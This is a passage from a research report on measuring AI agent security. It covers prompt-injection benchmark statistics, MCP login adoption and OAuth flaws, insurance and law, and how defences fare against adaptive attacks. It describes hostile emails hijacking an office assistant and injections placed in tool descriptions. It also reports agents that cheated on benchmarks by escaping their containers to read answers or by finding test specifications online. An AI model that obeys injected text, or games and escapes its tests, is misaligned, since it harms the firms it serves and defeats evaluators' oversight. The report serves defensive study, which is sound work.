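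The 11% and 81% results are unusually comparable, because the model and the scoring stayed the same and only the attack changed. Without a shared test, the institute would have had to build the simulated office itself, and sceptics could have blamed the increase on easier tasks. But the 11% figure greatly understated what a determined attacker could do, even though anyone who reran the older attacks would presumably have got about the same result.

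### What 100 test cases can show

Suppose a tester sends the office assistant 100 hostile emails and five succeed. The measured success rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably consistent with that result) runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. For the firm that receives 1,000 hostile emails a year, the expected annual loss could be between about $33,000 and $226,000.

Comparing two products takes more data. If five in 100 attacks succeed against one assistant and one in 100 against another, a gap at least that wide would appear about one time in five even if the two were equally secure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between attack success rates of 5% and 1%, a tester needs about 280 cases for each assistant. Detecting a difference between 5% and 4% takes about 6,700 cases for each. In the earlier hypothetical figures, the standard cut the success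 rate from 5% to 1% at first, but only to 4% once attackers had adapted. A test the size of AgentDojo could detect the early benefit but would probably miss the later one.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent, which AgentDojo's are not. Its 105 Slack cases share five attacker goals. An agent that always fell for one of the five and never for the others would fail 20% of the cases, and replacing that one goal could bring its failure rate down to zero. The 105 cases therefore provide less information than 105 independent cases would.

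AgentDojo also makes only one attempt per case, while a real attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 25 independent attempts is about 72%. If the true rate per attempt were 1.6%, that chance would be about 34%, and at 11.3% it would be about 95%.

When the US institute tried each of five attacks 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have reached nearly 100%. Some attacks must therefore have kept failing, and a firm would want to know which ones.

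### Getting the same result again

Baek and colleagues examined how well others could check 22 of the 66 studies in their review. They chose the studies that had attacked agents and released at least some of their code, attack texts, data or evaluation scripts. They also examined 11 benchmarks, ten of which came from the same 22 studies.

The 22 teams released anything from a selection of prompts to a complete test environment. Even a complete release may depend on a commercial model or outside service that has since changed. Baek and colleagues therefore warn that a public artifact (their term for released material) doesn't prove that anyone can reproduce the result. They also chose the 22 studies for having artifacts, so the sample can't show how common artifacts are in the field. The ratio of 22 out of 66 doesn't measure openness either, because the 66 include taxonomies and threat models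 that may have had no experiment to release.

Baek and colleagues also list incomplete records of the execution state as an obstacle to reproducing results. The execution state is everything that can affect what an agent does next. Two runs with the same model and prompt can diverge because a tool returned something different or the agent's memory held something from an earlier task. To make a test of the office assistant repeatable, the tester would have to record the model's version and settings, the standing instructions, each tool's version and permissions, the initial contents of the inbox and memory, and a log of every step.

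Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared their own defence with others on AgentDojo. They could not fully reproduce the published results of four entries, including CaMeL, so they copied the published figures into their table and marked them as non-replicable. They had a working copy of CaMeL, which they timed on two of AgentDojo's four settings, but they couldn't match its published scores. A shared test and working code may therefore not be enough to reproduce a result, though this doesn't show that the original figures were wrong, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues were promoting a rival defence.

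Some disagreements between results come from how runs are counted after they finish. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) audited 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating agents in *Rollout Cards*. None reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs alongside the headline score. Most dropped these runs without showing how many there were, while others scored them as if the agent had got the task wrong.

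How a team counts crashed runs could change the result of a security test without anyone noticing. Suppose 20 of 100 runs crash before the assistant opens the hostile email, and five attacks succeed in the other 80. The team would report an attack success rate of 5% if it counted crashes as resisted attacks, or 6.25% if it left them out.

Masters and colleagues found much larger effects in tests of general ability. On a machine-learning benchmark, changing only the definition of a pass lowered the pass rate from 34.2% to 13.3%. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking when a different grader scored the same outputs.

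### Comparing one study with another

Nearly every study of agent security reports an attack success rate, but Baek and colleagues found that the term had at least six meanings. Different studies counted an attack as successful if the model produced forbidden text, chose a malicious tool, disclosed information, completed a harmful task, manipulated another agent or changed something in an outside system. Baek and colleagues propose separating three levels. If the invoice email makes the office assistant's model write that it will attach the price agreement, the model is compromised. If the assistant then searches for the file, the agent is compromised. The attack has what they call system impact only if the file leaves the company. A study that counts any of these three levels as success will report a higher rate than one that counts only system impact, even for the same assistant.

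Two studies of systems with several agents reached different results about agents connected in a chain. In one, attackers intercepted messages between agents, and chains were particularly vulnerable. In the other, an attacker tried to extract personal details from other agents' memories, and chains leaked less than most arrangements. The results don't contradict each other, because the attackers had different powers and goals, but a designer who read only one of the studies could draw the wrong conclusion about chains.

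The sample contains little evidence for a buyer who wants to compare defences. Only seven of the 22 studies tested a defence, and Baek and colleagues note that this count doesn't show whether the attackers adapted to the defences. Sixteen of the studies and ten of the 11 benchmarks covered single agents.

Using the same benchmark doesn't make results fully comparable, because people keep changing it. The original AgentDojo had 629 security cases, and the version that Bhagwatkar and colleagues used had 949. *Render Before Reading* (2026) used 130 pairs of user task and attacker goal, and scored them under two rules. Under the strict rule, an attack succeeded only if the agent completed the attacker's action with the right details. The relaxed rule also counted the agent's failed attempts.

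The result can also depend on where the attack enters. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models identical attack texts, placed either in the result a tool returned, as in most tests, or in the tool's description, which the model reads before deciding which tool to use. Gemini-3-Flash obeyed 8.8% of the attacks in tool results and 74.6% of those in descriptions. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%.

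Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 changed order between the two tests. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about 39 pairs, so a model's rank on one test was a poor predictor of its rank on the other. Some of the swaps probably involved models with nearly equal scores. The typical change in estimated risk was also small. Testing only tool results understated the worse of the two rates by 1.4 percentage points for the median model.

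A threat model helps a buyer decide which ranking to use. An outsider who can only send email can't edit a tool's description, so a buyer worried about that attacker should give more weight to the results for tool outputs. The buyer would need the ranking for tool descriptions if it planned to install tools from suppliers it didn't trust.

The harness matters as well. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed about 31,000 runs from 22 benchmarks of general ability. They measured how far a ranking would hold up under similar tasks and different harnesses, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a single benchmark, their formula is:

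*Reliability* = *M* ÷ (*M* + *T*/*t* + *H*/*h* + *R*/(*t* × *h*))

*M* is the variance from lasting differences between models. *T* is the variance from models suiting some tasks better than others, *H* is the same for harnesses, and *R* is the remaining variance. The test uses *t* tasks and *h* harnesses.

Adding tasks shrinks every source of error except *H*/*h*. If *H* is as large as *M* and the test uses two harnesses, reliability can't exceed 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67, even with infinitely many tasks. Using four harnesses would raise that limit to 0.8. In the real data, adding any number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097.

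Rankings of complete systems (a particular model in a particular harness) had reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994, while rankings of models alone had reliabilities between 0.148 and 0.841. A firm that buys a finished assistant can therefore trust a ranking more than a developer choosing a model for a new harness can. These were not security tests, so the figures may differ for attacks, but the finding by Sakib and colleagues suggests models' security rankings are at least as fragile.

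### When a repeatable score is wrong

Teams that use the same flawed test can reproduce each other's results and all be wrong. Agent Security Bench, another test of prompt injection, counted an attack as successful if the agent used one of the attacker's tools. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that the test added those tools to the agent's shortlist even when the agent had not chosen them. When they let the agent choose from all the tools, including the attacker's, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 9%.

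AgentDojo had milder problems. In some cases the attack text overwrote information the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill, so the user's task was impossible even if the agent ignored the attack. In others, the check for whether the agent had completed the user's task was too strict. In the Slack task about the article, the summary counted only if the recipient had exactly one new message, so an agent that sent the right summary and one extra message failed. Correcting such cases raised one model's utility under attack from 61% to 72%.

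Part of that increase comes from a disagreement about what to measure. If the extra message is the attacker's link, the agent fails under Debenedetti and colleagues' definition because it completed the task with a harmful side effect. Bhagwatkar and colleagues wanted to credit the finished summary and count the link separately, as a successful attack. Either choice is reasonable, but a firm needs to know which one a score is based on.

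An agent can also look secure because it does very little. In *Render Before Reading*, no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under the default instructions, but the model often put off financial actions when the request left out details. The researchers could test its resistance properly only after telling it that it had enough information to act.

How users phrase requests matters for the same reason. In the banking tasks of *AutoDojo* (2026), attacks on Gemini-2.5-Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the most up to the agent, and 13.9% when the request specified everything. "Answer the routine ones" leaves a lot up to the agent, so a test that used only precise requests would probably underestimate the office assistant's risk.

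Attacks that take effect slowly are even harder to test for. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. The gap may not be complete, because Chu classified the papers alone, and Baek and colleagues describe a benchmark, AgentLAB, that plants false memories in one phase and exploits them in a later one. But if the hostile email leaves a false procedure in the office assistant's memory, a test that clears the memory after every case will miss any damage the procedure causes the following week.

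### The case against relying on benchmarks

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes three weaknesses in such tests: agents can cheat, tests go out of date, and results vary from run to run. Its argument came from an April 2026 workshop on autonomous agents in computer security at Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science, and mostly concerns agents that look for software vulnerabilities.

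Cheating is a particular problem when testing whether an agent can break into software, because the tester must give the agent skills it can also use to break into the test. In the paper's hypothetical benchmark, BrokenBench, an agent is supposed to find a flaw in a program. Instead, it gets out of its container, reads the answers on the host computer and receives full marks. Real agents have done similar things. In one web-search benchmark, agents that had read about 30 million tokens began to recognise that they were taking a test and looked for its specification online. A separate audit found that agents could cheat on every task in some popular programming benchmarks.

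An office assistant under attack has less reason to break into its own test, but the other two weaknesses apply to it directly. Attackers learn new methods and developers may train models on published attacks, so a score on last year's emails is weak evidence of how the assistant will handle this year's. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that researchers kept using intrusion-detection data from the 1990s for more than a decade, although it was obsolete within two years of its release. Agents also take different steps each time they run a test, so an average score can hide an occasional disastrous run.

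McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, tried to measure such weaknesses. Their method, BenchRisk, lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead someone who relies on it and 196 possible countermeasures. Each weakness has a severity and a likelihood, and a benchmark earns points by reducing either. For example, developers who can run a test as often as they like can tune a model to it. BenchRisk gives this weakness a severity of 0.8 and an initial likelihood of 1. Restricting access cuts the likelihood by 70%, which earns the benchmark 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 points.

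All 26 benchmarks scored with BenchRisk had a significant weakness in at least one of five areas: coverage, clarity, consistency, correctness and how long the results stay valid. These benchmarks were for language models in general. The severity ratings are expert opinions, and when five reviewers separately scored the same benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 countermeasures. BenchRisk is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a precise measurement.

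Under any shared standard, keeping a test secret stops developers from training on it but also stops outsiders from rerunning it. McGregor and colleagues accept that research may need open benchmarks, while restricted ones may serve buyers better.

### A standard sandbox, reporting rules and refreshed tests

Participants in the 2025 workshop behind the report by Nichols and colleagues repeatedly said that the lack of a standard testing environment limited side-by-side comparisons. In a common sandbox, every team could start with the same tools, permissions, inbox and memory. This would hold constant much of the execution state that Baek and colleagues want researchers to record. A company could still change the model behind a commercial service, which is one reason Nichols and colleagues also want version numbers for agents.

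Governments have also begun to work on common methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) ran a joint exercise in testing agents, partly to develop shared best practices. Institutes from countries including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom took part.

Masters and colleagues propose standardising the record of a test while leaving researchers free to choose the environment. Their "rollout card" stores what the agent did in each run, including runs that failed. It also records how the researchers calculated a score from the runs and what they left out. If a firm couldn't publish its employees' emails, it would record on the card what it had removed and why.

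Published records let other people investigate new questions without paying for new runs. Masters and colleagues examined the published records of a tool-safety study and found that the agent had made a forbidden tool call in 20.6% of the responses the study had certified as safe. They could not have discovered this from the original scores alone.

Other proposals deal with tests that go out of date. AutoDojo generates new attacks in place of AgentDojo's fixed ones. With a filter called PIGuard in front of the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro, none of the fixed attacks succeeded, but 8.2% of the new ones did, a higher rate than the fixed attacks had reached without a filter. The filter also cut the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%, which a test of attacks alone would not have shown.

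Public competitions are another source of new attacks. In the contest with 13 leading models, CAISI and its partners found that attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was rare. A tester with a limited budget might therefore collect attacks that stay useful longer by focusing on those that beat the most robust models.

Each update to a benchmark makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest managing a security benchmark like a consumer price index, which tracks the prices of a set of goods that statisticians update as people's shopping changes. They would keep some tasks fixed for comparisons over time and regularly replace the others. They also recommend repeating each task and reporting the worst results as well as the average. To detect cheating, testers could hide random values in places an agent doesn't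 need to look to complete the task, and distrust the score of any agent whose output includes one.

### Before-and-after evidence

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about a shared system for running tests. Kapoor and Stroebl built software that runs many evaluations in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines, and used it for 21,730 runs with nine models and nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They report that it cut evaluation time from weeks to hours and eliminated common programming mistakes. They also published the logs, which Hardy and colleagues later used in their analysis.

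These are real benefits, especially for a small team without the resources to build such a system. But faster tests with fewer bugs do not necessarily bring independent teams' results into closer agreement. The benchmarks also covered general abilities, such as coding and customer service, and did not include attackers. Hardy and colleagues found that model rankings could change with the agent's harness, even when the tests were run with shared software.

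Some security conferences, including USENIX Security, have volunteers check the code and data behind papers. The volunteers can award separate badges if the materials are available, if they work, and if the main results can be reproduced. A badge for reproduced results is stronger evidence than a public repository, because someone other than the authors has repeated the experiment. It is harder to tell whether the review itself improves research. Where applying is optional, authors with the most dependable results are probably more likely to apply, and their papers would have been easier to reproduce anyway.

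Researchers could isolate the effect of standardisation by giving several teams the same agent and asking each to measure its attack success rate, half with their own methods and half with a shared test. If the second group's results agreed more closely, the difference would be due to the shared test. None of these studies ran that experiment. The US institute changed the attacks in its retest, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues changed the rules of tests that were already shared.

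Masters and colleagues come closest to a direct test, because they re-scored the same agent outputs under different rules. In their most extreme case, the choice of rule accounted for a gap of 20.9 percentage points. A common reporting rule could remove such gaps if researchers agreed to use it.

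## Are the standards adopted, and do they speed the adoption of agents?

Reporting rules, login rules and certificates have no effect until people use them. "Adoption" can mean that organisations take up a standard, or that they take up agents because a standard exists. Researchers have measured the first fairly well and found that convenient standards spread much faster than protective ones. Most of the evidence for the second is self-reported by interested parties.

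### A popular protocol with an optional login

Adoption is best measured for MCP. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits rose from more than 90 million in November 2025 to more than 700 million a year later. Soria Parra and Delimarsky, who maintain the protocol, took the figures from public package registries for five programming languages. The number of downloads can exceed the number of users, because an automated system may download the same kit every time it rebuilds a program.

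Other measures also show rapid growth. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) found 33,319 MCP-related code repositories on GitHub, with growth peaking in March 2026. Actual use kept rising after that. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August as in January. The foundation, which oversees MCP, did not give the number of calls, so the January total may have been low.

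MCP's first release, in November 2024, had no login rules. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) traces the four revisions since then. The March 2025 revision introduced rules based on OAuth, and later ones tightened them, but a server's developer may still leave authorisation out.

Three studies have counted how many deployed servers do so. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) confirmed 7,973 live MCP servers among 28,715 candidates from search engines that index internet-connected machines. Padilla (2026) ran four scans in July 2026 for *Exposed by Design*. For *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried 179 servers from two public directories and reached 76. The software vendor Zuplo (2026) also surveyed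 people who work with MCP in late 2025.

| Source | Basis | Servers open without a login |
|---|---|---|
| Zuplo | Survey of technical professionals | About 25% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 servers found through search engines | 41% |
| Padilla | 464 servers in one scan | 23% |
| Sohail | 76 servers from two directories | 9% |

The samples differ too much to show a trend, and the scans missed servers inside company networks, where an office assistant's file store might be. Many open servers also have little worth stealing. Zhou and colleagues found mostly tests and demonstrations in a random selection, although one server exposed more than 5,000 customer records that a company had meant to keep internal. Of the 464 servers in Padilla's scan, 193 had disappeared three days later.

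Some MCP servers require a login but don't follow MCP's own authorisation rules, which are based on OAuth. Zhou and colleagues found OAuth on 30% of servers and a fixed, password-like key on another 29%. Padilla found OAuth on only 34 of the 414 servers he tested, but he excluded servers that refused connections without a login, so his sample leans towards open ones.

Servers can adopt OAuth and still implement it insecurely. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. The most common flaws involved dynamic client registration, which lets an unfamiliar agent program register itself with a server. Some servers let anyone register a program and choose where its login codes are sent. An attacker could register a program, persuade an employee to approve it, and receive the code that opens the employee's account.

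The researchers tested only servers that offered dynamic registration, and they had to exclude 316 because of strict company access controls. The 119 servers are therefore not a random sample of OAuth servers, and the excluded servers may well be better protected. The result shows that flawed OAuth is common, but not that every OAuth server has a flaw.

In July 2026, MCP's maintainers changed the rules again, deprecating dynamic registration in favour of another method. Of the OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues found, 46% had advertised dynamic registration. Zuplo's *MCP compatibility matrix* lists 22 client programs, which connect agents to servers. By November, only two were known to support the July revision, a testing tool and a software library. Twelve of the 22 don't publish which revision they use, so the true number may be higher.

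### Endorsement, claimed compliance and working controls

A supplier endorses a standard by announcing support for it. It claims compliance by stating on its website that it meets the requirements, or by holding a certificate to that effect. A control works if testers attack it and fail to get past it. These three measures can differ widely for the same product. The office assistant's supplier could support MCP and hold an information-security certificate while its file server still sent login codes to strangers.

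*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 facts about each of 30 prominent agents, based on public documents and any corrections from developers, without testing the agents. Developers had four weeks to comment and gave substantive replies about only four of the 30 agents.

| What public documents showed | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No compliance standard | 5 |
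| Support for MCP | 20 |
| Reference to an AI safety framework | 15 |
| Isolation in a sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Defences against prompt injection (consumer-facing agents) | 7 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

Of the 240 entries about safety and evaluation, 135 were blank. A blank means the researchers found nothing public, so some developers may have kept their agents' controls or tests private. Still, a buyer relying on public documents could check a supplier's certificates much more easily than its agent's resistance to hostile email.

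Most of the certificates were general, such as ISO 27001 or SOC 2 (an auditor's report on how a service company protects its customers' data). They cover a company's security practices but give little information about how its agent responds to an injected instruction. HubSpot reports that an outside firm tried to break into its agent product, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results.

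Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStripes*, tried to grade agents by the strength of the evidence. Their scale runs from zero to seven "stripes", and a product can earn more than two only if its safety controls have worked in actual runs. They applied it to 30 public code repositories, using only code and documentation. Seventeen earned one stripe, one earned two, and the other 12 could not be graded because the language models acting as judges had not seen the necessary files.

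The scale's rules limited those agents to two stripes, so that limit isn't a finding about their quality. The grades were also unstable, with only 11 of 22 staying the same when the judges saw a different selection of files. The choice of documents can similarly affect the verdict of an auditor who relies on them.

Even an accurate verdict can go out of date. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the public MCP registry, which held 21,643 servers in August 2026. Among servers with more than one version, 51% had changed what they advertised between versions, and 4% had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same name.

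### Why the connection spread faster than the lock

MCP saves work as soon as somebody adopts it. Connecting ten agents to 100 tools could take 1,000 separate connectors without a common protocol. A common protocol reduces that to 110 implementations, one for each agent and tool. MCP also becomes more useful to the agents that support it as more tools do, and vice versa.

The maintainers also supply kits of ready-made code. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) found that 81% of 1,723 applications used an official kit. The protocol doesn't specify how a person should oversee an agent's actions, so each developer has to decide this.

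A tool supplier has to do the work of adding a login up front, but preventing an attack may mostly benefit its customers. Zuplo's *OAuth 2.1 authentication for MCP servers* estimates that adding a login takes days. Suppose, hypothetically, that the work costs the supplier $4,000 and removes a 5% yearly chance of a $200,000 loss. The login prevents $10,000 of expected loss in the first year, which is more than it costs. But if customers would bear 80% of that loss, the supplier saves only $2,000 that year, and it may reasonably leave the login out unless a customer insists on one.

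Requiring a login can also prevent AI tools from connecting to a supplier's server. When Microsoft released a hosted MCP server for its Azure DevOps programming service in August 2026, Claude, ChatGPT and the coding tool Cursor couldn't connect to it. InfoQ's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server Reaches GA* (2026) attributes this to Microsoft's login system, which supported neither dynamic registration nor its replacement.

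The best remedy may be to make the secure option less work than the insecure one. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) describes an MCP extension that lets a company's administrators approve tools once for all staff. The tools are then connected when employees log in to their work account, whereas previously each employee had to authorise every tool separately. Okta was the first login provider to support the extension, Anthropic added it to Claude, and suppliers including Atlassian, Figma and Linear added it to their servers.

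Hosting companies can remove even more of the work. Smithery, a commercial host for MCP servers, puts a login in front of every server it runs, which protects even those whose developers never thought about logins. Sohail found that 53 of the 56 Smithery servers he reached required a login, and the other three failed to connect properly. Among 20 servers hosted elsewhere, ten required a login and seven were open. Sohail acknowledges that developers who care about security may be more likely to choose Smithery, so the default login may not explain the whole difference.

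### Does insecurity hold agents back?

Riggs and colleagues found that people who replied to the US government agreed that security worries hold back the adoption of agents. These respondents chose to reply, and many had an interest in the answer. Security companies sell products to address those worries, and developers and trade associations want guidance that suits them or their members. The respondents may be right, and some see customers hesitate every week, but their agreement is opinion and doesn't show how many firms would deploy agents if security improved.

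Surveys have similar limits. In Zuplo's survey, 38% of respondents said security concerns were blocking wider use of MCP, yet 72% expected to use it more over the next year. If both percentages cover the same people, at least 10% gave both answers. For them, security concerns may have been a reason to expand their use more slowly or to keep agents away from certain data.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI. This is closer to a measure of behaviour, but it is self-reported. The leaders gave errors and malfunctions as the reason, and a standard that stopped hostile emails would not reassure a manager who worries that the assistant will quote the wrong price.

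ChatGPT users' tool calls, however, multiplied in the same year that researchers were finding thousands of servers that required no login. Poor security evidently didn't stop that growth, although growth might have been faster with better security. Banks and hospitals may also have held back, which the total wouldn't show if less cautious users made most of the calls.

MCP probably did speed the use of agents by making them easier to connect, though even here other causes are hard to exclude. During the same months, OpenAI was giving ChatGPT users more tools and easier ways to find them. The July revision of MCP also made it easier for suppliers to handle heavy traffic, so a jump in use in August could not show that the revision's new login rules had increased trust.

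The central-login extension offers a better test, because it removes one obstacle and reached some companies before others. Carleton argues that repeated authorisation "slows MCP adoption", so burdensome controls, as well as missing ones, may delay adoption. Researchers could compare tool use at companies whose login provider supported the extension in June 2026 with use at similar companies whose provider did not. If use had been growing at the same rate in both groups and then rose faster in the first, the extension would be a likely cause. Even then, total harm might not fall, because wider use can cancel the benefit of making each agent safer.

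### Buyers, insurers and legislators

A tool supplier will spend the $4,000 on a login if a large customer makes a $50,000 contract depend on it. Corporate buyers have asked for general security certificates for years, which probably explains why Staufer and colleagues found these so much more often than outside tests. Buyers who want protection from hostile email would have to ask for something more specific, such as the results of adaptive attacks on the version they are buying.

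The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects NIST's voluntary work on agents to influence purchasing requirements and, potentially, what regulators expect of banks and other supervised firms. Earlier NIST documents have had this effect, but Pillsbury's note is a forecast for clients, and it also advises them to consult lawyers. Operators of connector directories, where users look for tools, can act faster by refusing to list a server that lacks a working login.

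Insurers could charge less to firms that control their agents well. Trout and colleagues say that insurers mostly don't, because losses caused by agents fall under "silent coverage", meaning older cyber or liability policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. A firm with such a policy pays the same premium however well it controls its agents. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses, which leaves firms to bear the risk.

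The office assistant shows why an insurer would want a standard. On the earlier hypothetical figures, a firm loses $100,000 a year under usual practice and $20,000 under the standard. If 40% of firms comply and the insurer can't tell which, it must charge everyone at least the average loss:

0.4 × $20,000 + 0.6 × $100,000 = $68,000

A complying firm would pay $48,000 more than its expected loss and might decide not to insure. If all the complying firms left, the insurer would have to charge the others $100,000. If the insurer had a certificate it trusted, it could charge complying firms $80,000 less than the rest, which is what the standard is worth. But if attackers adapted and succeeded 4% of the time, each certified firm would cost the insurer $80,000 a year against a premium of $20,000. Insurers therefore have good reason to want frequent retesting.

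Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers consider which standards a customer's auditors have applied, and that reinsurers encourage insurers to make some standards a minimum condition for cover. Insurers set a precedent in 1894, when they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the hazards of electricity. Trout's employer, the company behind AIUC-1, would gain if insurers followed this advice.

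So far, insurers may also be poor judges of how well their customers manage AI risk. The report cites a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed it adequately. In another survey, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, but the gap suggests that some underwriters are too optimistic.

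Legislators have passed many new AI laws but have done relatively little about agent security. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These risks include a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The security measures that developers must describe are those that protect unreleased model weights from theft or tampering.

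At $2,000 each, 500,000 thefts through the office assistant would have to succeed to reach $1 billion, and all of them would have to belong to one incident. The duties also fall on the company that develops the model, while the firm that uses it sets the permissions that let a price agreement be sent outside the firm.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, follow the same pattern. New York will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028. Those audits could show whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and may indirectly cover agent security if the framework includes prompt injection. None of the three laws sets rules for an ordinary agent's logins, permissions or handling of hostile text.

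### How the web came to be encrypted

The spread of HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, shows how a protective standard can become widely used after a slow start. HTTPS dates from the 1990s, but in 2015 browsers loaded only about 40% of pages over it. A site's owner needed a certificate to prove control of the web address. Most owners had to pay for one, install it by hand and remember to renew it. As with MCP's logins, owners did the work while visitors got much of the protection.

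Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, began issuing free certificates in late 2015, along with software that could install and renew them automatically. Hosting companies then took over the remaining work from site owners. In 2016, for example, WordPress.com turned on encryption for every site it hosted, whether or not the owner had asked. Browser makers pressed sites to encrypt by offering a faster version of the web's basic protocol only over encrypted connections, and from July 2018 Google's Chrome labelled every unencrypted page "Not secure".

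HTTPS had existed for two decades without reaching most of the web. Its use then doubled within five years, once it cost almost nothing and sites were embarrassed not to have it. When Let's Encrypt announced its billionth certificate in February 2020, it put the encrypted share of page loads at 81%, up from 58% in June 2017. The changes in cost and reputation overlapped, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

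MCP's central login and Smithery's default resemble the first half of that history. To match the second half, agent software would have to warn employees before they connect a tool whose server accepts requests from anyone. Prompt injection is harder to warn about. A browser can check in a fraction of a second whether a connection is encrypted, but no program can yet check as quickly and reliably whether an agent will obey instructions in a hostile email.

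## Do systems built to a common standard suffer fewer successful attacks?

Laboratory tests show that a few of the controls in agent security standards stop most hijackings, but there is much less evidence that firms suffer fewer attacks because they adopted a standard. Counting the firms that follow a standard is also a less reliable way to measure protection than counting the websites that use HTTPS. HTTPS encrypts every visit to a site that turns it on, whereas many of the controls in agent standards work only some of the time.

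A laboratory test can show that a control works on a particular agent, and an adaptive test can show whether it still works when attackers try to get around it. Showing that a standard reduces losses requires data from real firms, because the standard also has to change what firms do.

### Laboratory tests of single controls

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, reviewed 98 sources, including research papers, security advisories and incident reports. They identified 284 distinct attacks and 452 safeguards, and recorded a pair whenever a source linked a safeguard to a particular attack. Of the resulting 660 pairs, researchers had directly tested 278:

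| Protection | Meaning | Pairs | Share of those tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Little of the attack still succeeds | 32 | 11.5% |
| Partial | Fewer or less harmful attacks, but important gaps | 107 | 38.5% |
| Limited | Weak, indirect or easily broken protection | 139 | 50.0% |

In the other 382 pairs, the safeguard may work against the attack, but the sources include no test of this. Only about one pair in 20 has strong evidence.

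The review covers safeguards that researchers wrote about, which differ from those that standards emphasise. The Frontier Model Forum's brief gives prominence to least privilege and isolation, for example, but only 48 of the review's 452 safeguards were meant to contain the damage from a successful attack, and just two concerned recovery. Publication habits probably distort the results as well, because researchers have a reason to report results that favour the attack or defence they invented.

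The ratings also involve judgement. Two people coded the sources separately before the team settled their differences. One recorded 280 attacks and the other 251, but only 164 matched. When both had recorded the same safeguard, they agreed on which part of the system it acted on only 41% of the time. Truong-Le and colleagues don't report an agreement score for the strong, partial and limited ratings, so the figure of 32 is best treated as approximate.

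### When the attacker adapts

A defence can do well in laboratory tests because the tests use old attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences of four kinds: instructions that remind the model of the user's task, training on examples of attacks, detectors that screen text, and checks that attackers aren't supposed to know about. Spotlighting, which marks text so that the model can tell what to trust, let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to get past the defence. Adaptive attacks also raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, from 2% to 96%. They got past PIGuard, the most resistant of the four detectors, 71% of the time.

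Secrecy gave little protection. An automated attacker succeeded 76% of the time against MELON, one of the hidden checks, when it knew nothing about it, and 95% of the time when it had full knowledge of its design and code. On a selected set of cases, the more than 500 people who took part in an online contest collectively beat every defence, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these figures, because they tested the defences on different tasks.

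All 12 defences try either to make the model resist an attack or to detect one under way. None limits what the agent can do after an attack succeeds. The results therefore weaken the case for a standard that relies on filters and reminders, but they provide little evidence about one that restricts permissions.

*AutoDojo* covers both approaches. Its attacker had six rounds to improve each injection and learned only whether an attempt had worked. These are the results for four of its ten defences, protecting an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model:

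| Defence | Method | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataFilter | Removes suspicious text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Detects suspicious text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
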